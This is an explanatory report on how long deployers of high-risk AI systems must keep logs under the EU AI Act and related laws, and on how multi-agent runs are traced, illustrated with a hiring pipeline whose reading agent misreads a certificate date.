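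Deployers must also use the logs they keep. Article 26(5) requires them to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, to pass information to the provider for its own monitoring. As datenschutz notizen points out, logs might show that a hiring system has started rejecting candidates from one region, or that a bank's reviewers approve every credit recommendation without really assessing it.

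Neither pattern shows up in a single log entry, and Article 26(5) does not set how often a deployer must review its logs. An employer that deletes its logs after six months but reviews them once a year loses half the year's records before each review.

A deployer that has reason to consider that a system may present a risk must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and must suspend use of the system. Both duties would apply if, for example, the employer found in the log that the reading agent regularly dropped certificates from foreign universities, so that qualified applicants with foreign degrees got low scores. The employer would not need to know the cause before suspending use.

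A deployer must alert the provider to a serious incident at once, and then alert the importer or distributor and the authorities. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring system could count as such a breach.

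The provider normally makes the formal report to the authority under Article 73. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the same rules apply to the deployer with the necessary changes, so it may have to report the incident itself. The report is generally due within 15 days of the reporting party becoming aware of the incident, but within 10 days if someone has died and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete, which helps an employer still trying to get the logs from its vendor.

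Many deployers seem poorly prepared for this. Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* draws on readiness assessments he ran for about a dozen organisations. Most mid-sized companies had retention policies, but they often could not prove that the policies covered the relevant AI systems or that anyone knew how to retrieve the logs. When he asked who decides to suspend a system and at what point, often nobody answered. He also found that deployers assumed the vendor's documents would cover them. This is one consultant's experience with a small group of clients, but the gaps he describes are easy to test for. For example, an employer can pick a candidate from last month and try to find her complete log.

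Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published the *Guía de registros*, a practical, non-binding guide to logs for providers and deployers. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's specialised technical guides*, the guide's principles for managing logs include confidentiality, integrity, availability and authenticity.

### Giving logs to the authorities

Article 26(12) requires deployers to cooperate in any action the authorities take over a high-risk system to implement the Act. It does not mention logs, whereas Article 21(2) requires providers to give an authority access to the logs they control if it makes a reasoned request. Despite this difference, it is hard to see how a deployer could cooperate in an investigation of a rejected application while withholding the log. The general wording of Article 26(12) may even cover more than Article 21(2), for example the step records from an employer's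 own tracing software.

The amended Act also allows the AI Office to order an operator to keep all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for an investigation. This power applies only to systems that the Office supervises, so it would not normally apply to an employer that bought its recruitment system from someone else.

### Banks and other financial institutions

Article 26(6) separately requires financial institutions that are subject to internal governance requirements under EU financial services law to maintain the logs as part of the documentation they keep under that law. A bank that uses AI for credit scoring would therefore keep the logs with its other regulatory records, whose retention period may be much longer than six months.

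The rule for financial institutions does not clearly replace the six-month minimum, so the safer reading is that the minimum still applies to them. Under Article 26(5), a financial institution that complies with its sector's governance rules is treated as having fulfilled its duty to monitor the system. Article 26(6) has no such wording for log keeping. For these institutions, it only determines which set of records the logs belong to.

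The rule also depends on who the deployer is, not on what the system does, so a bank's recruitment logs seem to belong with its financial documentation too, although hiring has little to do with financial services. Under Article 74(6), however, the financial supervisor enforces the Act only if the use of the system is directly connected with providing financial services. The bank would normally answer to its financial supervisor for the credit system and to another authority for the recruitment system.

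### Fines

A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, and Osborne Clarke reports that the 2026 amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a small or medium-sized company with a turnover of €40 million could be fined up to €1.2 million.

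These are maximum fines. An authority must consider, among other things, how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether it was intentional and how well the company cooperated. Member States can also provide for warnings and other measures. An employer that deletes its logs after three months is in breach even if every hiring decision was fair. If a faulty setting caused the deletion and the employer reported and corrected it, the fine should be far below the maximum.

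Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, with the same rule for smaller companies. This could apply to an employer that tells the authority it has no logs without first asking its vendor for them.

Each Member State decides whether and to what extent its public authorities can be fined. A city that loses the logs of its benefits system might therefore be fined in one country but not in another.

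## How other laws lengthen or shorten the retention period

The AI Act sets a minimum of six months, but how long a deployer should keep records depends largely on other laws. Data protection law requires an employer to delete records about people once it no longer needs them. Rules on financial records, discrimination claims and defective products can make it useful, or even compulsory, to keep the same records for years.

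### Why data protection law favours deletion

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to nearly every log of a hiring system, because the entries concern identifiable candidates. Its data minimisation principle allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and its storage limitation principle allows the organisation to keep data that identify people only for as long as that purpose requires. The GDPR does not set a fixed retention period in months.

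It is hard to read Article 26(6) of the AI Act as letting an employer rely on data protection principles to delete its logs after a month. The article allows other laws, data protection law in particular, to set a different period. But almost every log about people contains personal data, so the minimum retention period would mean very little if each deployer could decide that it no longer needed its logs.

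The AI Act itself contains a specific deletion rule. Article 26(10), as the European Commission reproduces it, requires prior or prompt authorisation when police use biometric identification on recorded footage to search for a suspect. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must delete the personal data linked to that use. This presumably includes log entries containing such data, even if they are only a week old.

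For the first six months, an employer can cite its legal obligation as the reason for keeping the log. A candidate who asks for erasure during that time will not normally get it, because Article 17(3)(b) of the GDPR exempts data that an organisation must keep by law. But this obligation does not start until December 2027, and it may never apply to an older system whose design stays the same. Today, a private employer usually has to justify keeping hiring logs, even for the first six months, by its own legitimate interests, such as finding errors and answering complaints.

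Keeping logs too long can lead to a larger fine than deleting them too early. The maximum GDPR fine for keeping personal data too long is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €80 million under the GDPR, compared with €60 million under the AI Act for deleting logs too early.

### The French guidance on logs

*Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021), a non-binding recommendation from France's data protection authority (CNIL), suggests keeping logs for between six months and one year. CNIL considers this usually long enough to detect a breach, and warns that a larger store of logs would attract attackers and tempt the organisation to use the data for other purposes.

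The recommendation allows longer periods in some cases. An organisation that uses its logs to check whether its own staff misuse sensitive data can typically justify keeping them for up to three years if it can demonstrate the risk and has documented procedures for investigating. It can keep them longer if a law sets a longer period or if the logs serve a specific purpose, such as proving that the parties to a lawsuit had access to the documents. The reasons must be precise and in writing.

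CNIL also says that an organisation cannot justify a retention period solely by the time limit for prosecuting people who misuse the data. By analogy, an employer probably needs a better reason for keeping records than the possibility of being sued. It should be able to explain what a particular record would prove in a particular kind of claim.

These periods are only a guide for AI logs, because the French authority was writing about logs that show who viewed, changed or deleted personal data, which organisations keep mainly for security. A hiring system's logs must also support monitoring of the system itself, which can take longer.

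### How a deployer justifies a period

The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to show that it follows these principles, so an employer needs a written reason for the period it chooses. One practical method is to work out when the record stops being useful for each purpose. To monitor the recruitment system, the employer needs detailed logs until its next review. To answer a complaint, it needs one candidate's records until the deadline for complaints has passed. Comparing this year's graduates with last year's requires scores but no names.

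The employer can best record this reasoning in the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. When an assessment is required, Article 26(9) of the AI Act obliges deployers to use the provider's instructions in preparing it. The employer must also tell candidates how long it will keep their data, or how it determines the period (Article 13(2)(a) of the GDPR). It should set the system to delete entries automatically when the period ends, because a period that exists only in a policy document has little effect.

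### Separating content from metadata

A single retention period for the whole log is often too long or too short. The content, such as the text of an application, reveals far more about a candidate than the metadata, such as the time of each step, the agent involved and the version of its model. The employer can delete the content sooner than the metadata.

CNIL recommends that logs refer to the data instead of copying them. It also recommends that organisations store logs apart from the main system, for example on equipment where the application can add entries but not overwrite them. If the original data have a retention period of less than six months, the log should contain only pseudonymous identifiers, or software should remove the expired content automatically.

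Pseudonymisation means replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. For an employer that has the key, the records are still personal data and need a retention end date. However, a longer period is easier to justify because a leak would do less damage. Even if the key is destroyed, the records may not be anonymous, since an unusual career history can identify someone without a name.

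Deleting content also destroys evidence, because the remaining step records may show that a file went missing but not what it contained. If the log includes a hash of each file (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), the candidate can supply her own copy of the certificate and the employer can check whether it matches the missing file.

The employer should not remove the content from a finished log during the first six months, because the duty in Article 26(6) covers the log as the system generated it. It is better if the provider designs the system from the start to log references to documents instead of their content. The employer then has to make sure that those documents remain available for as long as it may need them.

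### Records about the recruiters

Logs also contain data about the employer's own staff. An entry showing that a recruiter approved 60 rejections in four minutes helps the employer check whether human oversight works, but it is also information about her performance. CNIL warns that logs can reveal how people behave at work, and recommends telling staff that logging takes place, what the logs record and how long they are kept. Using security logs for another purpose may amount to misuse, so an employer that wants to check the quality of oversight should define that purpose in advance.

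National labour law adds further limits. In Germany, the works council has a say in the introduction and use of technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. French employers must inform and consult their works council before they introduce means of monitoring staff. Article 26(7) of the AI Act also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system.

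A works council might ask the deployer to delete recruiters' names from the logs after a month. An agreement within one company seems unlikely to count as "national law" that can shorten the six-month minimum. Replacing the names with codes and restricting access to the key would give recruiters much of the same protection without deleting any entries.

### Financial records and other fixed periods

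Banks have the clearest legal reasons to keep some records for years. MiFID II, the EU's directive on investment services, requires firms to keep records of client calls and messages about orders for five years, or up to seven if the supervisor asks. Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to keep documents from their customer checks for five years after the customer relationship ends.

Neither rule is about AI logs, so a bank has to decide which file each log entry belongs to. Suppose a chain of agents checks a customer's identity and then calculates her credit score for a 20-year mortgage. If the bank grants the mortgage in 2028 and she repays it and leaves the bank in 2048, the bank must keep the documents from the identity check until 2053. It may also have to keep the log entries that form part of this evidence until then, but that does not justify keeping every step of the credit scoring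 for 25 years.

Some national laws directly set a retention period for logs. Article R249-16 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure, as translated by French Business Law, requires a record of who collected, viewed, changed, shared or deleted certain data, and sets a retention period of six years. A public authority whose AI log also serves as that record could not delete it after six months.

### Time limits for discrimination claims

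The most important reason to keep a hiring system's logs longer is that a rejected candidate may claim discrimination. EU law leaves the time limit for such claims to the Member States, and the limits vary widely. In Germany, a rejected applicant normally has two months from receiving the rejection to claim compensation from the employer in writing, and then three months to sue. In France, Article L1134-5 of the Labour Code allows five years from when the discrimination comes to light. A German employer will therefore hear of most claims before the six-month minimum retention period ends, while a French employer may hear of them years later.

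An employer without records is in a weak position if a candidate claims discrimination. Once the candidate has established facts that suggest discrimination, EU law requires the employer to prove that there was none. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an employer's refusal to give any information about a hiring process can be one of those facts. An employer that deletes a log on schedule has not refused to give information, but it must still defend its decision without the log.

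The candidate can also ask the employer to keep the evidence. Under Article 18(1)(c) of the GDPR, if she needs her data for a legal claim, the employer must keep storing them even though it no longer needs them itself. This helps because the AI Act does not expressly pause deletion when someone complains. But she has to ask before the data are deleted, and many candidates will not suspect anything until later.

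### The revised Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), can make logs relevant for ten years or more. It entitles people harmed by defective products to compensation without proof that the manufacturer was careless, and it treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.

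The directive offers little to the rejected candidate because it covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover a lost job opportunity or discrimination as such.

A hospital has more reason to pay attention, because a patient may still be able to sue years after the hospital could have deleted the log. Suppose a company places diagnostic software on the market in March 2029, and the software misses a patient's tumour in June 2030. The hospital could delete the log in December 2030 unless another rule required it to keep the log longer. If the patient learns of the error, the defect and the manufacturer's identity in January 2032, she has three years to sue, until January 2035. In any case, she must sue within ten years of the product reaching the market, or within 25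 years if the injury emerged too slowly for her to meet the ten-year limit.

The main defendant is the manufacturer, followed by the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the patient can sue the company that stored or shipped the product. If none of these can be identified in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

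A hospital that only uses the software is not on the list, but a hospital counts as a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use, or if it substantially modifies one outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Adding an agent to a diagnostic pipeline could make the hospital a manufacturer if the agent changes the product's purpose or performance in a way the original manufacturer had not foreseen and increases the risk.

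A claimant who has made her case plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court can require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, so handing over thousands of coded log entries may not be enough. Trade secrets do not block disclosure, but the court can protect their confidentiality.

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The court must presume a defect, however, in any of these situations:

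- the defendant does not disclose the evidence it was required to disclose;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement that is meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use;
- the claimant faces excessive difficulties, for example because of technical complexity, but shows that a defect is likely.

The fourth situation can also lead the court to presume the causal link. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive's preamble mentions a product without the means of logging that EU or national law requires as an example of the second situation. Once Article 12 of the AI Act applies, a high-risk medical device that cannot record its own operation might therefore count as defective until its manufacturer proves otherwise.

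The outcome is less clear if the defendant had a log and deleted it. The duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it does not cover a log that the defendant lawfully deleted years earlier. The claimant could still argue that the missing log makes her case excessively difficult to prove.

The directive's disclosure duty applies to defendants, so it does not require a hospital that deployed the system but is not being sued to hand over its logs, although national rules of procedure may. The manufacturer may want the logs too, for example to show that staff uploaded the wrong scan. Proving this would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient for a defect, because the directive rules out reductions for a third party's contribution. But national law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the hospital, and the logs would then be central evidence in that dispute.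 The patient may also sue the hospital for negligence, because the directive leaves national negligence law in place.

None of this justifies keeping every patient's full log for 25 years. The hospital can keep version numbers, settings and change records for ten years with little difficulty, because they contain hardly any personal data. It makes sense to keep the main steps of each patient's run with the medical file.

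**National law.** Member States have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the older national rules. Courts must interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as possible. The new national laws should be very similar, because Article 3 forbids stricter or more lenient versions. The main exception is that countries may hold manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

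### Retention rules outside the EU

An employer that hires in several countries may have to keep different records about similar decisions.

| Place | Who must comply | Which records | How long | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | employers with five or more employees | applications, personnel records, selection criteria and data from automated-decision systems | at least four years from the record's creation or the personnel action, whichever is later | 1 October 2025 |
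| Colorado | developers and deployers of technology that materially influences important decisions about people | records reasonably necessary to show compliance, such as version identifiers and change logs | at least three years, from the decision for deployers and from the record's creation for developers | not yet; duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea | businesses that develop high-impact AI or use it in products or services they offer | documents on risk management, explanations, user protection and human oversight | five years by default | 22 January 2026 |
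| China | network operators | logs of network operation and security incidents | at least six months | 2017, with the current version in force since 1 January 2026 |

California's rule comes closest to a duty to keep the result of each hiring decision. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) confirms the four-year minimum and the starting date. The period used to be two years, according to the law blog Data Protection Report (2025). The data include information about individual applicants and data reflecting employment decisions (California Employers Association, 2026). An employer in California that rejected the candidate on 15 January 2028 would have to keep her score until at least January 2032. The employer is responsible for discrimination even if a vendor operates the tool, according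 to *AI in Hiring*, a guide by the accounting firm Windes.

California's privacy regulator has separate rules on automated decisions that start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that these rules cover only larger or data-heavy businesses, and only systems that substantially replace human decisions. A small employer may therefore fall outside the privacy rules but still have to keep its hiring data for four years.

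Colorado has replaced its first AI act, passed in 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026 and that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. Section 6-1-1703 of the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, contains a duty to keep records but does not mention step records. A deployer must send a rejected applicant a plain-language account of the technology's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review on request. To show that it has done this, the deployer will need a file on each adverse decision.

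The state's rules for applying the law were still in draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The draft kept the January date and offered only an assurance that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

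South Korea's default period is longer, at five years according to the law firm Baker Botts, but most employers would not have to follow it. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* gives the starting date. Another law firm, Shin & Kim, explains that a deployer under Korean law is a business that provides AI products or services using another company's AI. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that, under the draft decree, a company that merely uses AI in hiring was a "user" without these duties. A recruitment agency that screens applicants for its clients might be covered, but even then the documents concern the safeguards around a system and need not show how it scored one person.

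China's minimum is the same length as the EU's but has a different purpose. Eduverse's *网络安全法(2025修正)* (2025) places the rule in Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law, among measures against network attacks and data leaks. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) confirms that the amended law took effect on 1 January 2026. A network log might show that the recruitment system was running on 10 January, but it would not normally contain the candidate's score.

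### A defensible period for an employer in France

Suppose the employer that rejected the candidate on 15 January 2028 is a private company in France. If it kept logs for six months, hers could be gone before she complained on 4 September. But keeping every application and every model output for the five years in which she might sue would be hard to reconcile with storage limitation.

A layered schedule is easier to defend:

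| Record | Delete | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full log, including what the agents read and wrote | 15 January 2029 | monitoring the system and answering complaints |
| Reduced record, with a code instead of her name | 15 April 2033 | discrimination claims |
| Anonymous statistics on scores and rejections | no fixed date | detecting bias over several years |
| Everything about a candidate who has complained | when the dispute is over | evidence |

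The first period runs for one year from the decision, which is the upper end of the French authority's usual range. It covers a full hiring cycle for an employer that recruits annually.

The employer keeps the reduced record for the five years in the Labour Code plus three months, because it may not hear of a claim until some time after the candidate files it. The record should contain the list of files received and passed on, the qualifications that the reading agent extracted, the scores before and after the checking agent's review, the version of each agent and the recruiter's decision. The extracted qualifications matter because the application may have been deleted before the employer hears of a claim, as the French authority has long recommended deleting an unsuccessful candidate's file two years after the last contact. The employer should store the reduced records separately and open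 them only when someone makes a claim.

The five-year layer is the most open to challenge. It covers every candidate, though very few will sue, and it exceeds the three years that CNIL considers sufficient in most cases of internal control. The employer can reply that it does not know who will sue, and that it needs the other candidates' scores to show that it treated the one who does fairly. If its impact assessment does not support that reasoning, it could stop at three years and accept the risk of a later claim that it has no evidence to answer. Even five years may be too short, because the French time limit starts when the discrimination comes to light, which could be long after the rejection.

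Under this schedule, the full log still exists when the candidate complains in September 2028, and the employer must then stop its deletion. If she had first suspected discrimination in 2031, the reduced record could still show whether her certificate reached the scoring agent and whether the checking agent lowered her score, but the checking agent's written reasons would have been deleted.

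## How a run with several agents is recorded step by step

Log entries from hundreds of applications arrive mixed together, so keeping them for years is of little use unless people can tell which ones belong to the same candidate. Web companies faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because one click on a website can start work in dozens of separate programs. They gave each run an identifier and passed it along with the work. The same method works for a pipeline of agents, with extra fields for the models' inputs and outputs.

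### From the first step to the stored trace

In the recruitment system, a run is everything that happens to one application. The recording works like this:

1. When the application arrives, the system creates a long random number that identifies the run.
2. Each time an agent acts, the tracing software opens a step record. The record contains its own identifier, the run's identifier and the identifier of its parent, which is the step that started this one.
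3. When the action ends, the software adds the end time, the result and any error, and sends the record to a store.
4. When an agent hands work to another agent or calls a tool, it sends the run's identifier and the identifier of its current step with the request.
5. The receiving software keeps the run's identifier and enters the sender's step as the parent of its own first step.
6. The store collects all the records with the same run identifier and uses the parent identifiers to arrange them as a tree.

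The records can arrive in any order, since the parent identifiers restore the structure. The identifiers also help when two machines' clocks are out of sync and a handoff seems to arrive before it was sent. However, tracing software usually sends a record only when a step ends, so an agent that crashes may leave no record of its last step.

A parent identifier shows what started a step, but not whose information the step used. If a coordinating program starts the four agents one after another, all four have the coordinator as their parent, and the tree contains no link between the reading agent and the scoring agent. An investigator then has to compare what the reading agent wrote with what the scoring agent received. Developers can add explicit links between such steps, but they must plan for them in advance.

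### How the identifiers travel

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines a common format for passing these identifiers on. They travel in a short line of text called the traceparent header, which the sender attaches to each web request. The standard gives this example:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

- The first two characters are the version of the format.
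- The next 32 characters identify the run.
- The next 16 characters identify the step that sent the request.
- The last two characters hold a flag that signals whether the sender may have recorded the step.

If the reading agent sends this header to the scoring agent, the scoring agent's software keeps the 32-character run identifier. In its own outgoing requests, it replaces the 16-character step identifier with the one for its current step. If the header is missing or unreadable, the software creates a new run identifier. A second header, tracestate, lets companies with different tracing products add their own references.

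W3C forbids personal information in either header, so an employer cannot use a candidate's name or email address as the run identifier. The employer needs a separate list that matches application numbers to run identifiers. Without it, the employer may have a complete trace of a candidate's application but be unable to find it when the candidate complains.

The format is settled. W3C first recommended it in February 2020 and made only editorial changes in the 2021 edition. *Trace Context Level 3* is an editors' draft of a later version. The standard covers only ordinary web requests, so other kinds of connection need their own rules for carrying the identifiers.

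### What a step record should contain

Two systems can pass identifiers correctly and still produce records that can't be read together, because they use different names for the same field, such as "model" in one and "engine" in the other. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, publishes shared field names to prevent this. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model and tool calls (a "span" is the record of a step), and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents.

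The table compares these conventions with the fields that someone investigating the hiring decision would want. The third column gives the Article 12 purpose that each field mainly serves.

| Field | Example | Article 12 purpose | In the conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and its version | reading agent, 3.2 | provider's monitoring | yes, where available |
| Model requested and model that answered | the general name and the dated version | spotting substantial modifications | yes |
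| Instructions | "List every certificate with its expiry date" | spotting substantial modifications | only if switched on |
| Input | application form and text of the certificate | spotting risks | only if switched on |
| Output | the finished candidate profile | spotting risks | only if switched on |
| Tool call and result | text extraction from a scanned file, and the text | spotting risks | tool name yes, content only if switched on |
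| Start, end and any error | 09:14:02 to 09:14:09, no error | both kinds of monitoring | yes |
| Permission used | read access to one candidate's files | spotting risks | no field of its own |
| Human approval | recruiter 7 approved the rejection | deployer's monitoring | no field of its own |

The log should have separate fields for the model name requested and the model version that responded. A provider may request a model by a general name, and the model's supplier may replace the version behind that name without changing the name. A log with only the requested name would not show the replacement, so nobody could judge later whether it was a substantial modification.

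Instructions rarely change from one candidate to the next, so the system can store each version once. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of structure in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* to record 380 runs of three agent systems. They kept facts about the whole run in one place, such as the task, each agent's prompts and tools, and the system's design. Each step record held the agent's name, complete input, output and any exchange with a tool. Their software intercepted the traffic between the agents and the models, so they did not have to rewrite the agents. They found that faults are much harder to locate when the inputs are missing.

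The permission is easy to forget because a permitted action does not look like a problem. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a financial firm that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads data on a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but the exchange can still breach the barrier between the two sides. Only someone with both agents' records can see this. A hiring system could have a similar problem if one agent may read health records for workplace adjustments and another may write comments on a candidate's suitability.

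Kaptein and colleagues sensibly treat human approval as one more step in the run. The record of that step should include what the recruiter saw as well as the click, because a recruiter who saw only "38 out of 100" could not have noticed a misread certificate. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, extend the idea to decisions about the system itself. They would log who approved a new model, who granted an exception, and on what grounds, next to the technical records. They write that such information is often in email threads and configuration files, so an organisation cannot reconstruct which version was running or who authorised it.

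A provider can add its own fields for permissions and approvals, but other companies' software will not interpret them automatically, so the provider needs to explain them in the instructions for use.

### The state of the OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are usable but unfinished. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and the old page, *Moved*, is now just a notice. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, that on 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release.

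They include standard names for creating an agent, invoking one, planning, running a workflow, calling a tool and calling a model. Greptime (2026), a vendor's blog post, notes that version 1.41 distinguishes an agent that runs on another company's service from one that runs inside the same program. This distinction helps investigators because the caller may have only its own records of a remote agent's work.

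This list has no separate name for a handoff, which would normally appear as one agent invoking another. Some development kits record handoffs explicitly. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, has built-in tracing for model calls, tool calls, handoffs and guardrails (checks on an agent's inputs and outputs), according to Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud* (2026).

Field names can still change, and they can differ within one pipeline. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, older tracing libraries should keep their existing names until the user switches to the new ones. If the reading agent uses an old library and the scoring agent a new one, a search for one field name may find only one agent's steps. The provider should therefore record which version of the conventions each agent follows. An employer that keeps traces for five years will probably need that information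 to read them.

A convention does not by itself make software record anything. Wang points out that agent steps appear in the record only if the framework or the developer produces them, and that these steps do not expose a model's private reasoning.

### The trace of the rejected candidate

Suppose the job requires a valid safety certificate. The candidate has one, issued on 20 November 2024 and valid until 20 November 2029. A shortened trace of her run, from 10 to 15 January 2028, could look like this:

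| Step | Started by | Who acted | Action | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | system | starts the reading agent | application form and scanned certificate |
| 2 | 1 | reading agent | tool call: extract text from the scan | "Issued 20 November 2024. Valid until 20 November 2029." |
| 3 | 1 | reading agent | model call: write the candidate profile | "Safety certificate: expired 20 November 2024" |
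| 4 | 1 | reading agent | handoff to the scoring agent | profile only, no scan |
| 5 | 4 | scoring agent | tool call: fetch the job requirements | a valid safety certificate is mandatory |
| 6 | 4 | scoring agent | model call: rate the candidate | 38 out of 100, "mandatory certificate has expired" |
| 7 | 4 | scoring agent | handoff to the checking agent | form, profile and score, no scan |
| 8 | 7 | checking agent | model call: compare score and application | score confirmed |
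| 9 | 7 | recruiter | approves the rejection on 15 January | saw the score and the one-line reason |
| 10 | 9 | drafting agent | model call: write the letter | "You do not meet a mandatory requirement" |

An investigator starts with the letter, which resulted from the recruiter's approval in step 9. The recruiter relied on a score that the checking agent had confirmed. The input of step 8 shows why the check failed. The checking agent had the application form, which mentions the certificate but gives no dates, and it never received the scan.

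The low score comes from step 6. Step 5 confirms that the certificate was mandatory, so the scoring agent applied a real rule to the profile it received in step 4. That profile already contained the word "expired".

The profile comes from step 3, and step 2 contains the text that the reading agent received. Both dates in that text are correct. The reading agent's model mistook the date of issue for the date of expiry, and everything after that followed from the mistake.

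Without the tool result in step 2, the investigator would know that the profile was wrong but not why. The result shows that the text extraction worked, so the provider needs to change the model or its instructions. If the extraction had misread a blurred scan, the provider would have needed better extraction software instead. The trace also shows that the checking agent cannot catch this kind of error until the system sends it the certificates.

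Once the employer knows the pattern, it can search its other traces for profiles in which the expiry date equals the date of issue, and help affected candidates who did not complain. The search works only if the log still contains the text of both the certificate and the profile. If the log kept only the extracted qualifications, the employer could not tell whether the extraction tool or the model had caused the error.

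Parent identifiers don't show which steps used the output of others. In the table, steps 2 and 3 have the same parent, and the "Started by" column doesn't show that step 3 used the text from step 2. That connection is in the input of step 3. In OpenTelemetry's format, each tool call has an identifier that reappears in the model's input next to the tool's result, so software can match the two automatically. But the input is one of the fields that someone has to switch on. Without it, the investigator can only see that one step happened shortly before the other.

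### Which evidence supported which claim

A provenance graph goes further than a trace by recording how pieces of information relate to each other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, treat a run as a graph with two kinds of points. One kind is things that happened, such as a tool call. The other is things with content, such as the text that the tool returned. Nine kinds of relation connect them, in four families:

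| Relations | Example from the hiring run | How someone establishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Use, generate, update | step 3 used the certificate's text and generated the profile | mostly from the log itself |
| Derive | the date in the profile comes from the certificate | by asking whether one text is a reworking of the other |
| Support, contradict, invalidate | "valid until 2029" contradicts "expired" | by reading both texts and judging |
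| Trigger, depend on | the handoff triggered the scoring; the score depended on the word "expired" | triggers sometimes from the log, dependence only by a test or analysis |

The difference between the last two rows matters for a hiring decision. The word "expired" probably caused the low score but did not justify it, because the underlying evidence contradicted that word. A plain trace shows that the scoring agent received the profile, and a provenance graph can also show that the profile contradicted its source.

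Some links in a graph like this are facts about the run and others are opinions, so Wang and colleagues want each link labelled with its origin. The software that runs the agents can record that step 3 used a certain text, but a person or another model has to infer afterwards that the text contradicts the profile. The least reliable links are those an agent declares about itself, such as when it cites a document for a claim, because the document may not support the claim.

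The scoring agent's reason in step 6, that the certificate had expired, is such a declaration. The model might have given 38 points anyway, for instance because of a gap in her career. To test this, the provider could repeat step 6 with the correct date and see whether the score rises. It should run the test several times, since the same model can give different scores to the same input. If the score stays at 38, the misread date was an error but did not cause the rejection.

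Few organisations will need a full graph for every candidate. Links of use and generation are easy to record once the trace exists, but checking support and contradiction takes a person or another model call for each claim. Organisations could reasonably record use and generation for every run, and work out support and contradiction when someone complains. The system could also run one simple check every time, comparing each date and qualification in the profile with the text it came from. That check would have stopped the error at step 3.

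Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain from source to final answer, and comparatively little work on runs with several agents. They built the catalogue by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed relevant studies.

### How much storage the traces need

Suppose the employer receives 10,000 applications a month and each of the four agents takes six steps per application. That makes 24 steps per application and 240,000 steps a month. The size of a step record depends mainly on whether it includes the full input:

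| Size of one step record | One month | Six months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 KB, with short extracts | 1.9 GB | 11.5 GB | 23 GB |
| 100 KB, with full inputs | 24 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |

Even the largest of these logs would fit on an ordinary laptop, so an employer of this size cannot credibly blame a poor log on lack of storage. The larger version poses a harder problem because it contains the full text of thousands of people's applications, often many times over, which the employer has to protect and eventually delete.

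Much of the 100 KB is repetition, because a model typically receives its whole context again at each call. The same application form may therefore appear in most of the 24 step records. The system can instead store each document once and put a reference to it in the step records. If the documents and instructions for one application take up 300 KB and the 24 step records take up 8 KB each, the total is 492 KB per application, or about 4.9 GB a month. This preserves the same evidence as the 24 GB version at about a fifth of the size, and the employer has only one copy of each document to delete.

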